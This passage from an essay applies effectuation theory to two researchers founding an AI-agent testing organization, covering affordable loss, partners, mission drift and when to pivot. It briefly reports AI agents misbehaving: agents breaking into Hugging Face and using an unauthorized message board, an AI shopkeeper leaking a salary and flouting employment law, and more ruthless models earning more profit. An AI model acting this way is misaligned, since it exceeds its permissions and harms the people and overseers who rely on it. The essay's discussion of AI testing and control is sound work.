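Short timelines are also an argument against staging. A large grant might let the researchers do in four months what their three stages do in nine. The five extra months are about 14% of a three-year window but only 4% of a ten-year one. Dew and colleagues concede that founders who use affordable loss will almost always invest less than their ventures turn out to need, and may miss the biggest successes in markets that grow explosively and need a lot of money quickly. AI is one of those markets. The researchers could reasonably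 keep the cap on their savings and ask for a grant in the first month, so that someone better able to bear the loss pays for the faster work.

### Losses that fall on other people

The cap covers only the researchers' own money and time. Like Sarasvathy's water pumps, an AI safety organization can harm people who never agreed to the risk, and it can do so in at least three ways.

An AI safety organization can speed up dangerous capabilities, even by recruiting people to work on safety. A commenter on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* recalls helping with recruitment workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute from 2018 to 2020. The clearest change the commenter saw was in a participant who had seemed uninterested in AI safety but decided to work on it. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The commenter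 still guesses that the workshops did more good than harm, but calls such effects "low-information, high-leverage bets".

Testing can also give false assurance. Suppose that 20 businesses each use an AI agent, and that four of the agents have a serious fault that would cause ten accidents a year if nobody watched the agent. Staff who review the agents' actions prevent nine in ten of these accidents, so four still happen each year. Researchers then test all 20 agents and find three of the four faults, which the businesses fix. The fourth faulty agent passes, so its owner stops paying staff to review it, and the yearly total rises from four accidents to ten.

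The tests caught 75% of the faults, but accidents more than doubled because the business stopped using its reviewers, who had missed only 10%. In this example, replacing the reviewers with tests would reduce accidents only if the tests missed fewer than 10% of the faults. If the business had kept its reviewers as well, there would have been one accident a year. Whether the tests do harm therefore depends on what the customer does after a pass.

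The third harm is to the field's reputation. If the researchers publish a false accusation against a developer, that developer may refuse access to every outside tester, including better ones. Careless growth can also hurt the field's reputation. One critic of Kidd's post argues that attracting many weak applicants and then rejecting them makes people resent the field and try to lower its standards. Kidd replies that he hasn't felt much pressure of this kind, and that MATS has raised its standards every time.

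Affordable loss can make all of these harms more likely, because it favours steps where the founder has little to lose, and some of the most harmful steps are of this kind. A researcher who finds a reliable way to make agents ignore their permissions can publish it in an afternoon. Her own possible loss is close to zero, so she would pass any affordable-loss test, but she can't take the method back once attackers have read it.

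### The argument about founders' appetite for risk

Kidd wants the field to attract more people who tolerate risk. He also argues that if good ideas are scarce, funders should take a "hits-based approach", backing many projects and expecting a few great successes to outweigh the failures.

A commenter replied that AI safety founders should be risk-averse. Investors like founders who take big risks because an investor can lose only what she puts in, while her gains have no limit. If she backs enough unrelated risky companies, she can expect to profit overall. The commenter argues that this reasoning fails in AI safety because the possible harm is as unlimited as the possible benefit. The commenter also cites the unilateralist's curse. When many people could each take an action alone, whoever takes it is likely to be the person who most overestimates its benefits.

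Kidd answered that he thinks it is relatively hard for a safety start-up to do significant harm, especially harm that outweighs its expected benefits, because so much of the economy is already working to make AI more capable. The exceptions he named were a new frontier AI developer the size of the French company Mistral, a toxic advocacy group, and perhaps Mechanize and Calaveras, which sell practice tasks to AI developers.

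An example with invented numbers shows what they disagree about. Suppose a funder puts 1 into each of ten ventures. Nine fail and lose the 1, and one succeeds and gains 20, for a net gain of 11. If one of the nine failures also does harm, so that it loses 30 in total, the result is 20 − 8 − 30 = −18, and the funder should have kept the money. But if only one venture in a hundred does that much harm, a hundred ventures produce ten successes, 89 ordinary failures and one harmful failure, for a net gain of 200 − 89 − 30 = 81.

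The commenter is right that a hits-based approach can fail in this field, but whether it does depends on how often ventures do harm and how much, and nobody in the exchange estimates either. People also disagree about whether some effects are good or bad. Another commenter thinks that companies selling safety-related training tasks do more good than harm, because models trained on them might lie less and break security rules less often, giving people more time to catch serious problems.

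Kidd's argument is stronger for some harms than for others. Two researchers can hardly speed up an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But the harm from false assurance depends on how much people trust the result, not on the size of the organization that gives it. People might trust a small nonprofit with a good reputation more than a large company that tests its own products.

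The two sides are also partly talking about different risks. Kidd complains that cautious people do not found things, which is mostly about risk to the founder's career, income and status. The commenter worries about risk to everybody else. A founder can take personal risks while being careful about risks to others, and a cap on her own losses makes the personal risks easier to take if she is cautious by nature. The remaining disagreement matters mainly to funders, who have to decide how many unproven founders to back.

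### A second limit, for harm to others

Besides capping how much of their savings they would risk, the researchers could set a second limit before each stage. They would list everyone the next step could hurt who has not agreed to the risk, then rule out any step that could plausibly do serious, irreversible harm, however little it costs the researchers and however much good they expect from it.

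The second half of that rule is deliberately strict because founders are poor judges of the benefits of their own work. A founder who is allowed to weigh harm to others against the good she hopes to do will usually conclude that the good is larger. To guard against the unilateralist's curse, the researchers could also give a veto to someone with no stake in the organization, and ask other testers who could have taken the same step why they haven't.

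The researchers can reduce some harms without forecasting them. They could agree to test the hospital's agent only if the contract requires staff to keep reviewing its bookings. Like Sarasvathy's umbrella, this condition means they no longer need to predict whether the hospital will relax its checks after the agent passes. They could put the agent's version and an expiry date on every result. They could also tell a developer about a fault months before publishing it, and omit from the publication the details an attacker would need.

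Limiting other people's losses still takes more prediction than limiting their own, which the researchers can do by looking at their savings and job offers. They have to predict how customers, developers and attackers will use their work, and whether someone else would do the same thing anyway. They can set this limit without knowing when powerful AI will arrive or how likely their organization is to succeed, but they must decide which harms count as plausible, and they will miss any that they fail to imagine.

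People can often judge whether a step is reversible even when they can't judge how likely it is to go wrong, which helps them set a limit on losses. The researchers can correct a mistaken report or end a contract, but they can't recall a published attack method. A developer that has trained its agents on the researchers' tasks can't easily undo that training.

If the researchers apply the limit too strictly, they will do nothing, since any test can give false assurance. Doing nothing can also hurt people, because the hospital may use its booking agent even if no one tests it, exposing patients to faults the researchers could have found. So the researchers should compare each step with what would probably happen without them. A test with a review clause in the contract is likely to leave patients safer than no test. If the hospital refuses the clause, the researchers should turn the work down,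 even if the hospital would have been their first paying customer.

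## Gaining partners who commit resources

The researchers can't know whether the hospital would accept a review clause until they ask for one. Under Sarasvathy's partnership principle, the crazy quilt, founders start asking before they have settled what their organization will be. According to *What are the practices of Expert Entrepreneurs?*, an introduction to the five principles, a founder who doesn't assume that a market exists can't know who her competitors are, so she takes her product to the nearest potential customer instead of studying competitors. People select themselves as partners by committing something, and they bring things she would otherwise have to buy, so she can begin with very little cash.

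Partners who commit early have more say in the venture than those who join after most of the decisions have been made. A founder who follows the principle gives partners influence over her organization, and an AI safety founder has to care more than most founders about who gets it.

### Telling a commitment from expressed interest

A partner who commits gives something up. If the hospital manager says she would love to see the results, she has only expressed interest. If she gives the researchers a test copy of the booking agent and two hours of a clerk's time each week, she has committed, even though she has paid nothing. The researchers can check for commitment by asking themselves what she would lose if they vanished next week. She would have wasted the clerk's time and might have to explain that to her boss.

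Suppose the researchers approach ten organizations. Eight are enthusiastic, and one of the eight lends them an engineer for a day a week. Only that one is a partner, and if the researchers count all eight, they will design a service for people who may never use it. This mistake is easy to make in AI safety because people in the field are so helpful. Petersson, who co-founded the start-up Andon Labs, writes that companies he would call competitors in any other industry share information freely because they want the same thing for the world. But a fellow researcher's praise is weak evidence that anyone will use a test.

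Sarasvathy and Botha (2022), in *Bringing People to the Table in New Ventures*, distinguish four approaches to negotiation (pitch, help, deal and ask) and treat the ask as the effectual one. A founder who says "Would you pay $20,000 for our agent test?" is pitching, and the answer is probably no. "What would a test have to tell you before you would lend us an engineer?" is closer to an ask, and the answer might describe a better test. An open question by itself mostly attracts free advice, so the founder should also name the resource she wants.

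### Why partners commit

Mumford and Zettinig (2022), in *Co-creation in effectuation processes*, asked why anyone would commit to a venture whose goal is still open. Earlier writers had tended to assume that partners reason effectually, as the founder does. Mumford and Zettinig reviewed earlier research, without collecting new data, and built a typology from two distinctions. The first is whether partners start from a goal or from their means. The second, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, is whether they calculate consequences or act because they believe something is right in itself.

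| Reasoning | Why the partner commits | Effect on the venture's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Expects a calculated return from a definite goal | Adds clear goals, which may clash with those of earlier partners |
| Effectual | Sees several useful ways to combine resources and expects to influence the result | Adds general aspirations and at least one specific goal |
| State-belief | Believes in the future the venture stands for, or trusts the founder, whatever the odds | Reinforces the existing goals or leaves them alone |
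| Change-belief | Thinks that using one's means to change things is right in itself | Adds new general aspirations |

They argue that whether a partner commits also depends on how settled the venture looks. When its future is hard to predict, people who are keen to create change are likely to commit, while those who calculate returns on a fixed goal are likely to commit little or nothing. Once the direction is clear, the most likely partners are those who believe in it, though those who calculate returns may also join. Someone who hoped to shape the venture effectually will probably look elsewhere.

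By definition, a state-belief partner ignores the odds, so she can commit when nobody knows them. Real partners also mix the types. A grant-maker, for example, may believe in a future with safe AI and still estimate how much each dollar reduces risk.

The typology still suggests that a safety founder should first approach people who share her aim, and expect companies with budgets to wait until she has something definite to sell. Believers will protect the goal but may spend years funding work that achieves nothing. Customers will notice sooner if a product is useless, though they bring goals of their own. Having both kinds of partner gives an organization some protection against each problem.

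### What partners offer and what they ask for

| Partner | What they can commit | What they are likely to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Grant-makers | Money without taking ownership, introductions to other funders | An account of how the work reduces risk, and results that fit their priorities |
| AI developers | Fees, access to unreleased models, engineers' time | Confidentiality, influence over publication, tests that improve their products |
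| Governments | Contracts, a legal duty to test, information that companies must give them | Neutrality, security checks, answers to current policy questions |
| Investors | Large sums quickly, advice, introductions to customers | Shares, votes and fast growth |

Grant-makers are the most natural first partners for work that nobody would buy. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant to Apollo, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour. But a founder who can't persuade the few large funders has no one else to ask for funding. Ronak Mehta, who co-founded Coordinal Research with Thibodeau, lost at least one potential funder. Mehta later wrote that he should have compromised to get the resources he needed, because his vision was significantly less likely to succeed without them.

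Partners can also decide an organization's legal form. Luthien, a safety nonprofit, began converting to a company because its accelerator, Seldon Lab, requires a for-profit structure. It also considered grant cycles too slow for the market it wanted to shape. The conversion is consistent with the partnership principle, since a partner committed and the venture changed to fit. The principle doesn't address whether the change helps safety.

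A government is the only partner that can commit to requiring others to buy. *AI Safety Needs Startups*, published in March 2026 by BlueDot, which runs the AI strategy course, argues that governments can mandate safety once companies can buy it. But a government may prefer to run the tests itself, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute, and the European postponement showed how long a legal duty can be delayed.

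### How Andon Labs found a customer before an idea

Petersson's January 2025 account of how Andon Labs got started in Y Combinator matches Sarasvathy's partnership principle almost exactly. The founders' first idea didn't work. Three weeks after they changed direction, they had revenue from something new, which made fundraising easy, but they still had no definite product. They had found a customer they liked and could build things for, largely through introductions from the AI safety community. Their second big customer came through the Y Combinator community.

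Andon sold mainly to researchers, and Petersson warned that this pool of customers is small. There are many academic researchers, but they don't have much money. Y Combinator tells founders that 100 passionate users are better than a million average ones, but this assumes the founders can later find many more like the first 100. For a small pool, Petersson preferred Y Combinator's advice to "charge more". Customers expect a young company to get its prices wrong, so they will try to negotiate before they leave, and in AI safety they may have no other supplier.

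Charging more can leave a company dependent on fewer customers, a risk he doesn't discuss. A company that earns $600,000 from 20 equal customers loses 5% of its revenue when one leaves, but it loses a third if the same sum comes from three. A safety company may need to do things that annoy its customers, which is harder when it relies on only a few.

Andon now runs businesses managed by AI agents. According to Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page, its team of eight is building "the Safe Autonomous Organization" and testing AI control, meaning methods that prevent harm even from a badly aligned agent. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the company began with a machine at Anthropic's office and within a year had added a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden.

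An AI agent called Luna manages the shop, which employs people for the physical work. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported in September that just over $60,000 of Luna's $100,000 budget was left after five months. Revenue was about $20,000, and Andon owed Anthropic roughly the same amount for the AI. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* has the shop "down $62,000", so somebody has probably confused the money spent with the money left. It also reports that Andon signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total, so Andon could lose more than Luna's budget.

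It is hard to judge whether Andon has drifted from safety. Luna posted an employee's salary in a public channel, and Andon had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law. People studying how agents fail at real jobs can learn from these failures. But Petersson also advises large companies to let an AI run a shadow copy of their business, to see how far they are from being replaced, and he has mentioned tests in which more ruthless models made more profit. If customers came to value Andon's agents more than its findings, they would have a reason to prefer the more ruthless models.

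### The case for paying for safety with profit

In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator who now runs the Safe AI Fund, argues that philanthropy and regulation can't expand safety work far enough by themselves. He compares AI safety to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that lets other companies do business online. But he concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to deal with some of the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems. This is a large concession because many AI safety founders worry most about those dangers.

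BlueDot also points to the money available from investors, who put an estimated $190 billion of venture capital into AI in 2025. One company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, comparable to what some of the largest AI safety grant-makers give in a year. But these figures cover AI companies of every kind, and investors may want to put very little of that money into safety.

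The argument about feedback is that revenue is a "reality check", because a research group can carry on for years by persuading grant-makers, while a company whose product nobody wants runs out of money. I think this is partly right. Sales show that buyers want a product, but they may want it for the wrong reason. For example, a hospital that needs a certificate for its insurer might pay more for a lenient test than for a strict one.

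Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, makes a more careful case in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026) because he says when it fails. He argues that some products can both make money and improve the safety of much more capable AI. For example, a tool that watches coding agents for leaks of private data might later help catch an agent that is deceiving its developers. He also expects automated safety research to be able to use $10 million to $100 million of computing power in 2026 or 2027, which may be easier to raise from investors than from donors.

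The whole case depends on how much of what a company learns from today's customers will apply to future systems. Hobbhahn thinks the product is a distraction if little of it will. He would keep theoretical research and most governance work in nonprofits. He thinks monitoring is the most likely to succeed but says nobody has yet verified this in practice. The two researchers can make a decent argument that what they learn will apply, since more capable agents will still have permissions they could exceed.

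### Thibodeau's questions about net-positive start-ups

In his April 2025 post, *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, Thibodeau asks which products are harmful no matter what and suggests some candidates: environments for training AI, software that helps language models act as agents, and evaluations of automated AI research. He doesn't set criteria, but asks for good examples, cautionary tales and views on legal structure. He had found it hard to combine a large market with important safety work outside cybersecurity and evaluations.

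One reader answered with a rough sorting:

- **Net positive:** companies that work on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), alignment, evaluations or security.
- **Net negative:** companies that set out to build AGI without a serious commitment to safety, or that shorten timelines or worsen the race between developers with nothing to compensate.
- **Debatable:** companies that apply existing AI to a specific problem, and developers that keep up with the most advanced models while investing heavily in alignment.

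Other readers disagreed about start-ups in general. One thought that almost all are good for the world and that the harm comes from a few that bet on building AGI or on speeding up AI research. Another thought that the ideas founders consider net positive are typically net negative.

A company's subject is a weak guide to whether it will improve safety. Evaluations are on the positive list, yet Thibodeau had already heard the objection that evaluators do developers' work for them and help them look safe. Another reader's ideal was a company worth billions if and only if AI safety were solved. Nobody knows how to build one, but a founder can ask of each product whether she would earn more if her customers' agents became safer, or whether it would be enough for them to look safer.

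### How partners pull an organization off course

Hobbhahn calls the main danger "getting pulled sideways". A company starts by selling safety evaluations to AI developers, who also want capability evaluations and training environments, which are more profitable. The company can always find an argument for accepting this work, such as a bigger budget for safety or experience that might transfer. He worries about his own motivated reasoning because such arguments are sometimes correct.

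If a company's best new contract each year takes a fifth of the staff time that still goes to safety, the company keeps 80% of its safety staff time after one year, 51% after three and 33% after five.

Evaluators have a further problem because they sell honest assessments. If one developer provides half of an evaluator's revenue, the evaluator knows that a harsh report could cost it that income, even if the developer makes no threats. The developer may also choose which version of its model to hand over, how long the tests last and whether the results become public. The final report could then be accurate but omit the most important test. Closer access improves the tests but makes the evaluator more dependent on the developer. Apollo Research holds that meaningful external testing needs embedded evaluators with the same access as employees, but a developer that grants such access can take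 it away.

Nobody has counted how often safety companies drift from their safety goals. A LessWrong reader of *AI Safety Needs Startups* was extremely wary of any start-up in the field because they thought the plan had failed so many times before. Someone replied that there are too few examples to call it a pattern and named Anthropic as the strongest one. In their view, the company began with safety and now clearly speeds up the frontier, though it has also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

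BlueDot replies that drift is often "a feature rather than a bug" when the original mission was a poor one. This is a fair point when nobody uses the founder's product. But customers will refuse to pay for a good idea that mainly protects other people, just as they will for a bad idea, so a founder can't tell the two apart from revenue alone.

### Comparing the remedies

**Several funders** make it easier for an organization to be honest, because it can better survive losing one. Suppose two testing companies each have $1 million in revenue, $900,000 in costs and $250,000 in reserve. The first earns $600,000 from one developer and $100,000 from each of four others. If it loses the largest and doesn't cut costs, its reserve lasts six months. The second earns $200,000 from each of five developers, so its reserve would last two and a half years after losing one. Having several funders isn't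 enough, however, because all five developers may prefer a lenient tester. At least one funder should want to hear harsh results, and that funder will probably be a grant-maker because there are so few customers.

**Published conflict-of-interest rules** let outsiders check an evaluator's behaviour against its promises. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks for fair market pay and refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome. It takes no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluation. These are good rules, and the two researchers could easily copy them. But they don't cover repeat business, and a developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time. They also don't mention product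 sales, which became relevant two months later, when Apollo announced a team to build monitoring tools for companies that develop or use advanced agents.

An organization's legal form matters most once it has investors. A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Apollo Research (2026) chose this form when it left its fiscal sponsor, and it reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for independent "mission directors" who may put the mission first. Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project, holds the first of these seats. Mission directors have one of three votes today, and would have one of five on a five-member board and two of six on a six-member board. Unless they have a veto, the other directors can outvote them at each of these sizes.

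*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, an article from the European Corporate Governance Institute, argues that changing who controls a start-up and who receives its profits in order to protect society will undermine that aim, particularly in companies without the star power of OpenAI or Anthropic. Ordinary start-ups use their structure to attract money and talent, and an unknown founder who restricts investors may get neither. Apollo's funding round was oversubscribed despite its mission seats, but Apollo was already well known.

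Fixed limits on the mission are the easiest remedy to adopt. The researchers have already decided not to sell tasks that make agents generally more capable. They could add that no customer may block publication and no fee may depend on a result, and give the law lecturer a veto over any change. These limits will hold only if the founders are willing to lose money over them, so they also need other funders. For two people with no investors, I would start with written limits and two different kinds of funder, publish the conflict rules at once, and choose a legal form only when a partner needs one.

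### Whether fixed limits make the logic partly causal

A limit such as "no training tasks that make agents more capable" doesn't make the logic causal, because it sets no goal and needs little forecasting. Sarasvathy's expert founders had similar limits.

The goal "reduce serious risk from AI" is different because no partner may change it. A founder who holds to it looks most like Mumford and Zettinig's state-belief type, who pursues a goal for its own sake without claiming to know the odds. Her logic is then goal-driven but not yet predictive. It becomes partly causal when she has to choose between partners. To refuse a developer's money because the work would do more harm than good, she has to predict the work's effects.

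The founder can also choose the order in which she approaches people. If early partners have the most say, she should sign those who share her purpose before those who want a product, so that the second group joins an organization whose limits are already set. A strict follower of the crazy quilt principle might object that this is planning, but I think this small amount of it is worthwhile.

Each limit the researchers set rules out some possible partners. Suppose 20 organizations would commit resources. If a third of them object to publication and a quarter of the rest want training tasks, ten are left. With five or six limits, there might be only two left, and the researchers would depend on them completely.

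### The researchers' first three requests

To the hospital manager:

> We test AI agents for actions they have no permission to take. Could you give us a test copy of your booking agent, with invented patients, and one clerk for two hours a week until the end of next month? The clerk would tell us which mistakes matter most to you, and we would look for those first. Your staff would need to keep checking the bookings, whatever we find.

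To the friends at the AI developer:

> We are about to test five public agents, including yours, and publish the results. Could one of your engineers spend half a day checking our findings on your agent and tell us what else your team would want to know? You would have thirty days to fix anything serious before we publish, but you could not stop us from publishing.

To a grant-maker:

> We are spending $30,000 of our own savings on three months of testing. Would you match it so that we can hire a third person and test ten agents? Our customers may pay for private tests, but they won't pay us to publish. What would you need to see at the end to fund a full year?

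If the hospital manager agrees, the researchers will have the outside partner they need to pass the first stage of their plan. They don't need the developer's permission to test a public agent, so if the developer refuses to help, they would lose only the engineer's advice. An offer would be harder to handle. The developer might propose $50,000 to turn the tests into training tasks, which would be more than the other two partners had put in together. The researchers could accept if the tasks only taught agents to stay within their permissions, but they would have to decline if the developer wanted tasks that made its agents better at everything.

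## Responding to surprises and deciding whether to change course or stop

Suppose the hospital manager agrees, and the clerk starts her two hours a week. In the third week she mentions that her colleagues worry about the booking agent putting two patients in one slot, and that none of them worries much about it exceeding its permissions. A few days later the company that sells the agent hears about the tests and asks, somewhat rudely, for the results.

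The researchers expected neither event. Sarasvathy's advice is mostly about using such surprises. The best evidence on recognizing when a plan is wrong comes from a rival group of researchers, who train founders to behave like scientists.

### Making use of a surprise

A founder following the lemonade principle responds to a surprise by going back to her list of means and asking what the event has added. The two researchers now know what hospital staff care about. Double bookings show up in the same records they already read for permission errors, so they can score both with almost no extra work. They have also found a company that has a strong interest in the results and may sell the same agent to dozens of other hospitals.

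The same events also remove options. The clerk's remark suggests that the hospital wouldn't pay for a test of permissions alone. Now that the vendor has written, the researchers have to decide whether to let it see the results before the hospital does.

A founder who plans from a goal can respond to a surprise by working out how far it has pushed her off course and correcting for it. An effectual founder may also change the goal. For the researchers, that brings back the danger of drifting away from safety, because double booking is an ordinary software fault.

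*Effectuation 101*, a page on the theory's own website, says successful entrepreneurs adapt their goals to "real feedback". But feedback is often ambiguous. If six developers turn down a free test, the researchers may need different customers, or nobody may want the tests. A founder who is good at turning setbacks into opportunities can find a new use for every refusal, and so may never treat one as a reason to stop.

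### How the demand for outside evaluators changed in 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026. Fortune reported that OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published reports on the breach on August 26. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed, among other things, that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and he committed Anthropic to this whatever its competitors did. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

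So within about two months of the breach, two leading developers had promised a kind of access that Apollo Research had argued for. A plan written in June could hardly have included this. Suppose the two researchers had started their first three-month stage on July 1. They could have used the change in several ways without abandoning anything:

- In the last days of August, they could have read METR's report on the agents' unauthorized message board, then spent two weeks, or about $5,000 of their budget, on a small test of the same behaviour. They would give several copies of a public agent separate tasks, leave a shared folder that none of them has permission to use, and record whether they use it.
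- In the week after Amodei's essay, they could have asked their friends at the developer who would staff the evaluator teams, and what those people would lack.
- They could have put the same question to METR and Redwood. An established evaluator that has to place staff inside several companies might be short of testers, and might pay the researchers to work under its name.

Demand for outside testing also fell in places. On August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking skills. In late September, after another incident, OpenAI said it would pause "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. A founder who hired three testers on September 13 might have had little for them to test by the end of the month.

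On September 29, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The signers are a wider group of possible customers, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

To a new founder, these promises are still only expressions of interest. A company that has promised to admit evaluators has not promised to admit these two researchers, and may well prefer groups like METR that have already done such work. The breach gave the researchers a good reason to run a cheap new test and ask people for things, but not yet to rebuild their organization.

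### When a surprise justifies a pivot

A pivot is a major change in a venture's product, customers or aim. The popular "lean startup" method tells founders to form hypotheses, run experiments and pivot when the results are negative. In *Isotropy: Knowing when and how to pivot* (2026), Bhuwania and Sarasvathy consider cases where the signals are mostly positive but point in different directions. According to Darden's summary for practitioners, *The pivot rules most founders ignore*, the paper distinguishes two kinds of isotropy: not knowing which information matters, and not knowing which of the people giving it will ever become partners.

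By the end of their first month, the researchers could easily have too many people asking them for different things. The clerk wants them to catch double bookings, the vendor wants private results, and a grant-maker wants them to test more agents. The developer wants training tasks, a journalist wants a ranking, and the law lecturer wants a file of accidents. All of these people are encouraging, and more interviews would only lengthen the list.

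Bhuwania and Sarasvathy describe three mistakes founders make when deciding whether to change course. Some change direction with every piece of feedback and never stick with one long enough to learn anything. Others wait for the signals to agree, which never happens. A third group ignores the conflicting signals and carries on, more because they are confused than because they are convinced.

Their rule is to pivot only when somebody makes a real commitment that brings the new direction within the founder's affordable loss. For example, suppose the researchers have spent $30,000 of their $90,000 cap and want to become an embedded evaluation team. They would need a third person and secure equipment, which would bring the cost to $25,000 a month for six months, or $150,000. They have $60,000 left, so they should not pivot, however enthusiastic everyone is. If an established evaluator then commits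 $20,000 a month, the researchers' share falls to $5,000 a month, or $30,000 in total, and they can pivot.

This rule is useful because a founder can apply it without forecasting demand. It also changes the questions she asks. Darden suggests replacing "Would you use this?" with "Would you pay for this now?"

The rule doesn't help an AI safety founder judge whether the new direction is worth taking. The developer that offers $50,000 for training tasks has made a real commitment, and the researchers would lose almost nothing by doing the work, so the offer passes easily. Bhuwania and Sarasvathy suggest falling back on personal values when the committed partners disagree, but an AI safety founder needs to apply her values before she looks at commitments. Otherwise, the richest partner will usually decide the direction.

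The rule also favours work that somebody can pay for. It will steer the researchers away from work unless a grant-maker commits on behalf of the people the work would protect.

Their main example, Nvidia, does not fit the rule well. Nvidia chased opportunities with AMD, Intel and Google, and lost out each time because of a larger company's priorities or market power. It then chose to make hardware for AI, which its chief executive called a "zero-billion-dollar market" because it had no customers or competitors. That may be a good example of ignoring noise, but a company that enters a market with no customers is not waiting for a customer's commitment. Nvidia is also a single, very famous success, and other companies must have followed their convictions into markets where customers never appeared.

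A pivot is also rarely a single decision. Kirtley and O'Mahony (2021), in *What is a pivot*, found that young firms changed strategy only after new information conflicted with or expanded their beliefs, and that even then they usually didn't. When firms did change, they tended to add or drop one element at a time. Darden's *Rethinking the pivot* notes that the three firms in the study that pivoted did so through several decisions that added up over time.

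A founder who applies the pivot rule only to big decisions could therefore pivot through a series of small ones without noticing. If the researchers add double bookings to the hospital test, then a report for the vendor, then a version of the report that advises the vendor on sales, no single change is a pivot, but after the third they would be consultants to a software company. Comparing the work with its original purpose every three months, when they already have to decide whether to spend more, would help them notice.

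### Training founders to behave like scientists

Researchers centred on Bocconi University in Milan have tested another way to handle feedback. In their scientific approach, a founder writes down a theory of why her idea should work, derives hypotheses from it, and tests them against thresholds set in advance. She then continues, pivots or stops, depending on the results.

Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues ran the first randomized trial in Milan in 2016 and published it in 2020 as *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*. They collected data from 116 Italian start-ups 16 times over about a year. Both groups received ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea was feasible, but only one group learned the scientific approach. The clearest result was that founders in that group pivoted more. They also seemed more likely to abandon their ideas,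 though the sample was too small to be sure.

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, combined that trial with three more, covering 759 firms in total. They recruited founders in any industry by offering free training from well-known business schools. The London trial also included established small firms. It followed its firms for nine months, while data collection elsewhere ran for up to 16 months.

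Instructors in these trials taught both groups to use the business model canvas (a one-page chart of how a company creates value and earns money), interviews, surveys and A/B tests, in which different customers see different versions of something. Control founders could use these tools however they liked. Founders trained in the scientific approach had to explain why the parts of the canvas should work together, turn that explanation into hypotheses, and use the tools to test them. The trials therefore compare scientific founders with founders who had conventional business training, and don't show how either group compares with effectual founders.

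A London founder who sold consumer electronics suspected that his customers knew little about technology and only wanted to solve a particular problem. If so, he should sell solutions instead of products. He advertised some memory cards as the right ones for specific devices and others in the ordinary way. The cards advertised for specific devices sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

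The results below give the difference between trained and control founders in each trial.

| Trial | Firms | Share that abandoned the project | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points (*p* = 0.647) | +€10,799 (*p* = 0.125) |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points (*p* = 0.044) | +€1,517 (*p* = 0.136) |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points (*p* = 0.084) | +€3,254 (*p* = 0.027) |
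| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points (*p* = 0.035) | +€12,228 (*p* = 0.164) |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points (*p* = 0.001) | +€6,999 (*p* = 0.030) |

Of all the firms, 34% abandoned their projects. Given the 9.8-point difference between the groups, that works out to roughly 39% of the trained founders and 29% of the others. Trained founders also stopped about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. That average includes firms that never stopped, so the trained founders who did stop may have saved more time.

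The 2016 finding about pivots changed in the larger sample. Most firms (59%) never made a radical pivot, which Camuffo and colleagues define as a major change to what the firm offers or whom it serves. Training did not change the average number of pivots, but it made founders 8.3 percentage points more likely to pivot exactly once and 3.7 points less likely to pivot more than twice.

The revenue result is the least certain. It was positive in all four trials, but many firms earned nothing, and one earned €1,489,026. A single firm with that revenue adds about €3,900 to the average of a group of 380, which is more than half of the €6,999 difference. The finding on abandoned projects doesn't depend on a few unusual firms.

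Camuffo and colleagues explain the results with two mechanisms. A theory helps founders rank their ideas, so they try the most promising ones early. Realizing that the theory might be wrong also makes them doubt their ideas more, so they want stronger evidence before committing. For example, a founder who thinks her idea has a 60% chance of success will commit to it if she requires 50%. If training raises her requirement to 65%, she will pivot to her next idea if she gives it a 70% chance, and stop if she gives it only 40%. This explanation is plausible, but they developed it after seeing the results and didn't test it directly.

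The training also changed behaviour only modestly. Research assistants interviewed the founders by phone and scored how scientifically they made decisions on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 2.23, and training raised it by about 0.32.

### Whether the founders were right to stop

Abandoning more ideas is an improvement only if the ideas were bad. According to Innovation Growth Lab's *Confused or unimaginative*, the team behind the first trial thought the method reduces two kinds of mistake. "Confused" entrepreneurs pursue ideas that should have failed their tests, while "unimaginative" ones miss ideas that would have worked. The higher rate of stopping could reflect fewer confused founders or training that makes people too critical.

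Coali, Gambardella and Novelli (2024), in *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes*, tried to find out which. They studied 382 entrepreneurs from trials in Milan in 2017 and Turin in 2018, apparently the same people as in the second and third rows of the table. Both groups attended eight three-hour sessions. Coali and colleagues tracked how much the entrepreneurs thought their projects were worth for up to 66 weeks, then contacted them again in 2022 and 2023.

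Trained founders who eventually gave up lowered their estimates of their project's value earlier than control founders did. If the trained founders had been too critical, the projects they abandoned should have been better than the ones control founders abandoned. But experts did not give the trained founders' abandoned projects significantly higher scores, and those projects were not significantly more likely to have raised outside money.

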